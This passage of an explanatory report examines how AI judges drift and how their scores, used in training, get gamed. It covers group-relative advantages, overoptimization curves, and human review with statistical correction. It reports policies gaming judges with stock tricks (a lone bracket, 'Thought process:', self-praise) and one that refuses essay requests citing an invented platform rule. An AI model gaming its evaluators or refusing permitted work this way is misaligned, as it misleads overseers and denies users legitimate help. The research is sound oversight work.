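### What anchors can't show

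If the anchor scores stay the same, the judge still scores outputs that resemble the anchors as it did before, but it may score other outputs differently. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a preference for one animal and had them score lists of invented words by how likely they found each list. The scores slightly favoured words that shared letters with the animal's name. This bias was sometimes enough to influence a model trained on the scores, but an anchor set of customer-service replies would almost certainly not reveal a bias like it.

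Anchors also can't show when an unchanged judge scores new kinds of output poorly. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this problem "judge drift", although it isn't drift by the definition used here. The risk is greatest when the judge's scores are used to train another model, because training can push that model's outputs steadily further from the anchors.

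## What changes when the judge's scores train another model?

When an AI judge monitors a product, developers read its scores. In training, a program uses the scores to change the model that wrote the answers, often before anyone has looked at the scores. Some kinds of drift then stop mattering, while others do lasting harm. A judge can also become steadily less accurate without drifting, because training changes the answers it has to score.

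### The training loop

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small open models with the group-relative method. Each run repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, picking words partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 9. To get finer differences, the researchers average the possible scores by their probabilities. If the judge puts 60 percent on a 7 and 40 percent on an 8, the answer gets 7.4.
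3. A program turns the scores into advantages.
4. The program makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go.
5. The updated policy writes the next answers.

The longest runs took 1,200 steps and about 120 hours. A judge that reasons before scoring needed as many processors as the policy.

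Training uses the judge's score to calculate one advantage for the whole answer, so the update doesn't separate the words that earned the score from the rest. If a good answer happens to end with a line praising itself, the update reinforces the praise too.

### Which drifts change the update

The advantage is an answer's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge drifts so that every score $S_i$ becomes $aS_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so

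$$\frac{(aS_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{S_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Uniform harshness therefore doesn't change the update, and neither does uniformly stretching or squeezing the scores, but other kinds of drift do. The table shows scores for four answers to one prompt, ordered from worst to best, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What the judge does | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as before | 3, 5, 6, 8 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
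| Takes two points off every answer | 1, 3, 4, 6 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| Adds four points to the worst answer | 7, 5, 6, 8 | 0.45, −1.34, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Gives every answer a 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gives three answers a 6 and the best a 7 | 6, 6, 6, 7 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the third row, the judge has started to overrate some feature of the worst answer, perhaps its confident tone. Training now makes the worst answer more likely and the second-best answer less likely, even though the judge's score for the second-best answer has not changed. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, makes the same point about any reversal of order within a group.

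In the last row, a difference of one point gives the best answer a larger advantage than it had when it was five points ahead of the worst. If that point is due to chance, training still gives it full weight. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation, which would make the best answer's advantage 2.5 in the first row and 0.75 in the last. However, a judge that squeezes its scores together then weakens the updates, so drift that the division would have cancelled matters again.

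In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) sort the differences between judge versions into much the same types: a moved origin, a changed order and a loss of resolution. They had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. The newer Qwen model was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient, which they class as mainly a moved origin. Yet 37 percent of the proposals in its top 30 percent were not in the older version's top 30 percent. Some of that turnover is chance, and ranking different proposals differs from ranking answers to one prompt. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an update has changed only the average score.

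The newer Mistral model gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. If scores in training were independent draws from that distribution, all eight answers in a group would tie about 56 percent of the time ($0.93^8$), and the policy would learn nothing from that group. In another 34 percent of groups, one answer would score differently from the other seven and receive an advantage of about +2.6 or −2.6.

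Real answers to one prompt are often more alike than different proposals are, which makes ties more likely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into code and revised each attempt seven times, with no change to its weights. The judge gave equal scores to 38 to 49 percent of the pairs of different versions. On a set of financial tables, picking the highest-scoring version, with ties broken at random, was no better than picking any version at random. On a more varied set, it achieved about a fifth of the improvement possible with perfect selection. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare whole systems but poor at the finer comparisons between answers to one prompt that training depends on.

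*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that random error in single scores also remains after subtracting the mean. If the error is as large as the real differences between eight answers, an answer that is really one standard deviation above the group's mean will get a negative advantage about 14 percent of the time. Over many prompts such errors mostly average out, so they slow learning, whereas a judge's consistent preference keeps moving the policy in the same direction.

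### When a constant shift still matters

A constant shift cancels only if it applies to the whole group. Suppose a provider is gradually introducing a new version of the judge, and the old version scores two of four equally good answers while the new one scores the other two. If the new version is harsher, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and they reflect only which version scored each answer. Shifts as large as those Sunkavalli measured between versions could easily outweigh the real differences between answers. A developer should change judges only between training steps, so that the same version scores every answer in a group.

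Pass marks are another exception. If the program gives a reward of 1 for a score of at least 7 and 0 otherwise, only the best of the four answers in the table passes. If the judge becomes two points harsher, none pass and the group gives no training signal. If it becomes two points more generous, three pass, and training no longer distinguishes the best answer from the other two that pass. Rubric rewards often add up many yes-or-no criteria, each of which works like a pass mark, so a stricter reading can change the rewards for some answers and not others.

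Adding a second reward doesn't by itself make a constant shift in the judge's scores matter, because the constant still cancels when the group's mean is subtracted. The shift does matter if the judge scores only some of the answers. Suppose one answer in a group of four automatically gets 0 for being in the wrong format, and the judge gives the others 5, 6 and 8. The answer with a 5 is slightly above the group's mean, so its advantage is 0.08. If the judge becomes four points harsher, the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the same answer's advantage falls to −0.51.

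The spread of the judge's scores also matters when they are added to other rewards. If the judge's scores vary by several points and a reward for brevity varies by only a fraction of a point, the judge's scores determine nearly all of the difference in total reward between answers. If the judge's scores later move closer together, brevity gains influence even though nobody has changed the weights. *GDPO* (2026) divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. This keeps one reward from dominating because of its scale, but it also gives a judge that barely distinguishes the answers as much influence as one that separates them clearly.

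### How an unchanged judge becomes less accurate

The most serious problem can occur even if the judge doesn't drift, and none of these calculations covers it. For example, a judge might pass 90 percent of good answers, 10 percent of ordinary bad answers, and 80 percent of bad answers that sound confident. Those rates stay the same during training, which changes only how often the policy writes each kind of answer.

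| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 60% | 60% |
| Bad answers that sound confident | 2% | 30% |
| Other bad answers | 38% | 10% |
| Answers the judge passes | 59% | 79% |
| Correct verdicts | 89% | 69% |

The policy is no better than before, but its pass rate has gone up by 20 points. An anchor set drawn from the early answers would show no drift, so the developer would have good reason to conclude that the policy had improved.

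Essay scoring has a weak form of this problem. Suppose a scoring engine overrates essays that begin with a famous quotation. To exploit this, a teacher has to suspect it, teach students to open with quotations and wait months for results, which don't show what earned the points. In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the judge scored 256 answers at each of 300 steps, or 76,800 in all. The updates reinforced whatever accompanied high scores, so nobody had to suspect a flaw first. Students also have other reasons to write well, whereas a model in training often has no reward except the judge's.

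The results can resemble bad coaching. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote another model's prompt to raise its scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimizer produced a prompt that put a stock preamble full of those words before every explanation.

Training can encourage a fault that the judge merely fails to notice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether the claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5 percent of the time when an edit should have made no difference, but changed it only 31.9 percent of the time when an edit should have changed it. They were especially poor at noticing more forceful wording, such as "may improve" becoming "substantially and consistently improves". If forceful wording raises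 the score even slightly on another criterion, training with such a judge will tend to produce more of it.

### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect. It studied reward models, which learn from people's preferences to give an answer a single score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and labelled the data used to train smaller reward models. The smaller models were then used to train a policy. As that training went on, the small models' scores for the policy's answers kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

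For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A policy that was at its best after 200 steps would thus have lost the whole gain by about step 540, with its training score still going up.

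Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had only the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that don't use a separate reward model.

Experiments with rubrics show a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models rescored the answers to 300 test questions. The researchers then counted how many of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel.

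With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained by the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The 2022 formula would predict a faster decline, but the training method and the measure of quality were different.

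The weak judge made the same kinds of mistakes throughout. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Training produced more answers that led to these mistakes.

Replacing the judge does not help when the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9 percent for things it should avoid. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to raise the score, and even a perfect judge would have rewarded it.

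Each setup had only one training run, and the panel consists of AI models that may share the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues show how serious shared errors can be. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. By that standard, policies trained by judges that scored without reasoning soon began to get worse, while those trained by judges that reasoned first kept improving.

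The researchers found out why by reading the answers. When asked for a short essay on good habits, one such policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note confirming that the refusal was correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. GPT-OSS-120B still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On a public test of creative writing with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy won about 90 percent of comparisons with a baseline model and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A panel of AI judges would give little protection against a trick that fools them all, but a person who reads ten of these answers will spot it.

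### Which errors a policy exploits

The usual tests of a judge poorly predict how well it will train another model. Two of Liu and colleagues' judges had nearly the same agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave high ratings to policies trained with the first judge and low ratings to those trained with the second. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a checklist judge that did worse than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

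Lyu and colleagues explain part of this by looking at the policy as well as the judge. Some judges of mathematics accept an answer that is only an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such a trick only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewards per step is the number of answers, times the share that use the trick, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of them and is accepted 60 percent of the time is rewarded about 3 times per step, while one that appears in 0.5 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times.

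A policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In those 12 runs, the trick with the highest expected number of rewards always came first, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9 percent against 93.3), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one.

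All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When few answers in a group succeed, each success gets a large advantage. In the first steps, judges that were vulnerable to these tricks accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. A successful trick therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

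These results come from one small policy that the researchers had first trained to produce the tricks occasionally. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Judges released in 2026 vary in how easily these tricks fool them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5 percent of problems and almost none of the other tricks, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening bracket on 85 percent.

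In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead gave the judge a known flaw and left the policy alone. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight setups, and never did in the other two. It took 116 steps to exploit a preference for particular words in one task and 460 steps to exploit the same preference in another.

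Exploitation began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, which fits how training uses a single advantage value to reinforce every word in an answer. Training without the bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Blocking a trick may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the first trick a policy had exploited, another appeared only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the policy wrote far too much because the judge favoured long replies. The researchers added a reward based on length, and other tricks appeared.

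### When the policy is also the judge

A developer can save money by having one model both write answers and judge them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this arrangement on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the solution, and Zhou trained it to favour the answers it accepted over those it rejected. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

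When the judge shares weights with the policy, the judge itself can drift, because every update to the policy also changes the judge. To separate this drift from changes in the answers, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones. Since that judge had not changed, the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Larger Qwen models and models from other companies also accepted more of the later answers. Even when three judges from different companies all had to accept an answer, 55 percent of the wrong answers passed. Using a different company's model as the judge therefore removes the drift, but the policy can still learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

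The low accuracy was partly deliberate. Zhou had the policy answer without working through the problem, so it was wrong about four times in five. The judge's pass rate can't exceed the true rate by more than the share of wrong answers, so fooling the judge can raise the score of a usually correct policy only slightly. When the same model reasoned step by step and was right 84 percent of the time, the judge's pass rate was only 9 points above the true rate. With Gemma as both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

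When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it was told to recheck the calculation. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and training with those verdicts produced no inflation. This method resembles hiding the first score from a supervisor who rescores an essay. But it needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match against the judge's own, so it would not work for essays or advice. On programming problems, it made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

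### When developers update the judge or the rubric

Another approach is to update the judge as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes WebRL, which trains web-browsing agents and uses the policy's own attempts to train its reward model. This should help with the problem in the invented example, because the judge can learn from confident bad answers once they become common. Singh and colleagues similarly found that retrained judges did better on newer models' answers.

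Updating a judge during training introduces drift on purpose. A change in overall severity cancels out within each group, but average rewards from before and after the update are no longer comparable. The source of the new labels matters more. People who label the policy's latest answers can correct the judge's mistakes, but a judge retrained on its own verdicts will learn to accept whatever it accepted before, much as the Texas engine would learn its raters' drift.

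Developers can also revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Rezaei and colleagues that draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers, so that the rubric can cover unforeseen faults. This is a change of rubric, not drift. PARCC's scoring directors did something similar when they ruled on unexpected kinds of answer, but a developer doesn't have to be fair to students who were scored earlier. The developer only needs to score every answer in a group on the same criteria and record when the criteria change.

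### What laboratories disclose

The leading laboratories publish very little about how they monitor the judges that train their commercial models. A survey of rubric-guided training found that developers often only partly document even their use of rubrics. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a laboratory rescores a fixed set of answers during training, what change would make it stop a run, or how many answers people read.

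The best evidence comes from experiments by company researchers. At Meta, Liu and colleagues checked the policies against a stronger judge on 1,000 held-out prompts and found the false refusals by reading a sample of answers. At the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud and colleagues ran their panel every 25 steps. They also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge, based on how differently the policy writes when it is given the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's scores gave no indication of when to stop. Neither paper shows that its company does the same when training products.

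Both groups did far more checking than a routine training run may get. Mahmoud and colleagues write that strong judges cost much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak ones. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports that its policy's tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but that cost and usage limits prevented training with that model as the judge.

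## How should the judge's scores on new outputs be checked?

Checking an AI judge's scores on new outputs requires scoring some of those outputs again, as testing organizations do in second scoring and backreading, because stable anchor scores don't show whether the judge is scoring new outputs well. The new scores can come from a trained person, another AI judge, or an objective check such as an answer key.

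### Choosing a reviewer

An objective check is the best choice where one exists, because it takes little effort and doesn't drift. A developer can mix questions with known answers into the judge's work, hide the answer key from the judge, and compare its verdicts with the key. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84 percent of the right answers but also 40 percent of the wrong ones. A developer should look at both rates, since overall accuracy can mislead. If 90 percent of the answers being judged are right, a judge that accepts every answer will be 90 percent accurate.

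Most AI judges score qualities that an answer key doesn't cover. A program can check the final number in a physics answer but not whether the explanation would help a student, and a judge that is reliable on the number may be unreliable on the explanation. Human scores have to be the reference for these other qualities, because the judge's scores are meant to predict human judgement. A second AI judge costs far less than human raters, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

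### How often AI judges share errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. They recorded whether each judge was right or wrong on each pair and calculated the correlation between judges' errors. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

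$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at about 92 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Those three judges were worth only 1.4.

The table shows what a second judge would add for a developer whose frontier judge picks the wrong answer in 80 of 1,000 pairs. It uses the average accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues found. The first row is hypothetical.

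| Second judge | First judge's errors it disagrees with (of 80) | Correct verdicts it disagrees with (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| Another frontier judge | 32 | 32 |
| Small open-weight judge | 44 | 304 |

The second frontier judge repeats 48 of the 80 errors. The small judge repeats fewer, but people would have to look at 348 disagreements to find 44 errors.

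Some of the overlap in frontier judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the test data, because good judges would all be marked wrong on those pairs. For the ten weaker judges, flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random barely changed the correlation. But frontier judges make so few errors that a handful of wrong labels would matter more.

Choosing a judge from another company is sensible but doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same architecture, or are more accurate. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the company made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

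Even a second judge of a different type may not catch many of the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing doubtful cases from one type of judge to the other helped little. Asking the same judge again usually helps even less. When Yang and colleagues sampled repeated votes from one judge, its errors correlated at about 0.7 for MiniMax models and above 0.94 for Qwen3 models.

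Shared errors can also follow a pattern. All seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested on edited scientific claims were worse at noticing when an edit made a claim more forceful than when it made the claim broader, so a panel of them could unanimously approve an overconfident claim. A developer can therefore use disagreement between AI judges to find outputs worth reviewing, but shouldn't treat agreement as confirmation that the scores are right. People also need to read some of the outputs on which the judges agree.

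### Random and targeted samples

Suppose a judge scores 100,000 outputs, and a program flags 10,000 of them because the judge had low confidence or gave an unusually high score. (High scores deserve extra attention because training reinforces those answers.) In this invented example, the judge is wrong much more often on the flagged outputs:

| | Outputs | Judge's error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
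| Flagged | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 7.5% | 7,500 |

Reviewers find errors in about one in three of the outputs the program flags, compared with one in twenty of the others, so targeted review is a good way to learn what the judge gets wrong. But 60 percent of the errors are in unflagged outputs, which targeted review alone would miss. The Texas routing system has the same weakness, which is why the state also needs its random sample.

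Targeted review also can't estimate the overall error rate unless the developer weights the results. Suppose one group contains 10 percent of outputs and has a 30 percent error rate, while the other contains 90 percent and has a 5 percent error rate. If people review 200 outputs from each group, they will find about 60 errors in the first and 10 in the second. Pooling them gives 70 errors in 400, or 17.5 percent, more than double the true rate. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives 7.5 percent (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%). This works as long as reviewers pick outputs at random within each group.

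Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and tested how to divide 200 checks among the groups to estimate its accuracy. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because most answers were in a few large groups. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.5 points. An ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only a little with proportional sampling, and taking equal numbers was worse than not grouping at all.

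If the aim is to correct scores, the best ones to recheck are those where a correction would change the result. Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, simulated a language test in which people could rescore 30 percent of the responses. Rescoring a random 30 percent raised the accuracy of candidates' overall results by 8.6 percentage points, while rescoring the responses whose correction was most likely to change a candidate's overall result raised it by 19.8 points. They then drew a separate sample to estimate the accuracy of the corrected results. In training, the equivalent is to recheck answers whose correction would change the order within a group.

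Random samples often miss rare faults. A random sample of 400 outputs has about a 98 percent chance of including a fault that affects 1 percent of outputs, but only about a 33 percent chance of including one that affects 0.1 percent.

### Estimating quality from a small sample

The developer has a judge's score for every output and human scores for only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. The average score that people would give to all the outputs equals the judge's average plus the average difference between people and the judge. The developer already knows the judge's average, and a random sample can estimate the difference. With judge scores $f_i$ on all $N$ outputs and human scores $y_j$ on a random sample of $n$, the estimate is

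$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

and its 95 percent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{gap}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_f^2}{N}}$$

where $s_{\text{gap}}$ is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge gaps and $s_f$ is that of the judge's scores.

Suppose a judge gives 100,000 outputs an average score of 7.2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.8. People score a random 400 of them and give 0.6 points less than the judge on average, and the differences between the human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. The estimated average human score for all 100,000 outputs is 7.2 − 0.6 = 6.6. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{1.44/400 + 3.24/100{,}000}$, or about 0.12. Almost all of it comes from having only 400 human scores, so having the judge score another million outputs would hardly reduce it.

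If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, the 400 human scores alone would give a margin of 0.20. Matching 0.12 without the judge would take about 1,100. The formula doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, but the reduction in human scoring depends on the judge's accuracy. In the example, the judge's scores correlate with the human scores at about 0.8. Sunkavalli's judges reached only about 0.5 on the Portuguese essays. At that level, the margin would be 0.19, barely better than the 0.20 without the judge.

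Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, discuss a refinement that gives a poor judge less weight, so that with enough human scores the judge shouldn't make the estimate worse. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that if the correlation between judge and human scores is $\rho$, a developer always needs at least $1-\rho^2$ of the human scores needed without a judge, which is 75 percent for a correlation of 0.5. In one of Kim's examples, the correlation is 0.84, and 65 human scores plus 2,000 judge scores give as precise an estimate as 200 human scores alone.

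### Why every checkpoint needs new reviews

The same estimate can detect a policy that has learned to fool its judge. In the earlier invented example, the share of good answers stayed at 60 percent during training, while the judge's pass rate rose from 59 to 79 percent. If people review 400 random answers at each point, they should get results close to these:

| | Before training | After training |
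|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on all answers | 59% | 79% |
| Human pass rate minus judge's, in the sample | +1 point | −19 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Margin of error | ±3.3 points | ±5.1 points |

For pass-or-fail scores, $s_{\text{gap}}^2$ equals the share of answers on which people and the judge disagree, minus the square of the average gap. The margin is larger after training because the judge is wrong more often.

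A developer who saved money by reusing the first correction would add one point to 79 and report 80 percent, which is 20 points too high. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that reusing corrections can cause serious errors with real data. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large's acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when Qwen 2.5 wrote them, but only 9 points higher when Gemma 3 did. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one look clearly worse. Fiedler compared different models, not checkpoints of one model, but training can change a policy's answers enough to cause the same problem.

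The choice of correction also matters. Choi and colleagues used an older method that corrects the judge's scores using the rates at which it accepts right and wrong answers. This method needed fewer human labels than checking random answers in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the older method, so those results don't show that judge scores are useless.

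### Should reviewers see the judge's score?

Reviewers should score each output before seeing the judge's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labeled quotes from community discussions by theme, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. The workers' majority decisions included 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 81 to 87 percent when they worked with them.

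This made GPT-4 seem much better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its labels scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Workers also took longer with the suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds), though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped. The themes were open to interpretation, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right, but reviewers who mostly repeat a judge's labels can't provide independent evidence about it.

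In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used questions with definite answers, asking 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People caught 82 percent of figures with wrong digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have caught without one. People sceptical of AI did better, while a bonus for the most accurate made no difference. People rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the correct value for each one they rejected, so a review screen shouldn't make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

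Earlier labels, as well as numerical scores, can also bias AI reviewers. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a wrong earlier label prevented 48 percent of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made and turned about 10 percent of their correct verdicts into wrong ones.

The prediction-powered estimate should use the reviewers' original blind scores, even if the software shows them the judge's score afterwards. If reviewers reconsider only the outputs on which they disagree with the judge, some will change their minds, but they won't find the errors they share with the judge, so the judge will look better than it is. Reviewers also shouldn't know which outputs a program has flagged, because they might look harder for faults in those.

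### Keeping the reviewers to a standard

The margin of error in these calculations assumes that human scores are the right standard, but reviewers differ in severity and their scoring can drift. In *VetScore* (2026), students and veterinary practitioners rated how harmful claims in AI answers could be. They used the scale in systematically different ways, and one practitioner's ratings stood out from the rest.

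Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tested whether a many-facet Rasch model can correct for rater effects. They reanalyzed ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of news summaries. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. Agreement was weak, with a quadratic weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50, partly because many raters gave mostly 7s. Three raters were generally harsh and three were lenient. One of the harsh raters also tended to give scores in the middle of the scale.

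Correcting for the raters changed the ranking. Before the correction, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, had the highest average score, and a model trained on human-written news summaries came second. After it, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of them and above the human-written summaries. Harsh raters had scored one of those two models, which would explain its low raw average.

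This is good evidence that the choice of raters can affect which model looks best, but weaker evidence that the corrected ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because a joint version didn't work, so the ranking depends on whether the separate scales are comparable. They had no expert scores to check the ranking against, and they call the work a proof of concept. The usual correction also misses drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order of rating, so a reviewer who starts half a point too lenient and ends half a point too harsh would appear to have average severity.

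Differences in severity between reviewers can easily be the largest source of error in a small check. Suppose five reviewers share the 400 outputs in the example with scores out of 10, and their severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Their average severity will typically be off by $0.4/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.18$ points, which alone gives a margin of error of 0.35, about three times the 0.12 from sampling. Having the same five people review more outputs won't reduce the error from severity.

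A developer can instead use the methods that testing organizations use for essay raters. Reviewers should pass a qualifying test. They should also score some outputs that experts have already scored, the equivalent of validity papers, so that the developer can measure each reviewer's severity. If each reviewer scores 40 of these outputs and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, correcting for the measured severity would reduce the margin from this source to about 0.14. Different reviewers should also score some of the same outputs, because a Rasch model needs that overlap.

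Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters in the top or bottom 2.5 percent on severity or use of the scale. This may suit a testing company with a thousand raters, but a team of five reviewers is too small for a 2.5 percent cutoff and needs a fixed limit instead, such as an average error of more than 0.3 points on the expert-scored outputs.

### What reviewing costs

Testing organizations often check 5 or 10 percent of responses, but they have to divide those checks among hundreds of raters. With a single AI judge, the number of checks matters much more than the percentage.

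The table assumes that a review takes three minutes, about Pearson's pace for high school essays, and that a trained reviewer costs $40 an hour, or $2 per review. It uses the standard deviations from the example with scores out of 10.

| Outputs the judge scores | Reviews at 5% | Cost | Margin of error | Margin with 400 reviews ($800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | $200 | ±0.25 | ±0.14 |
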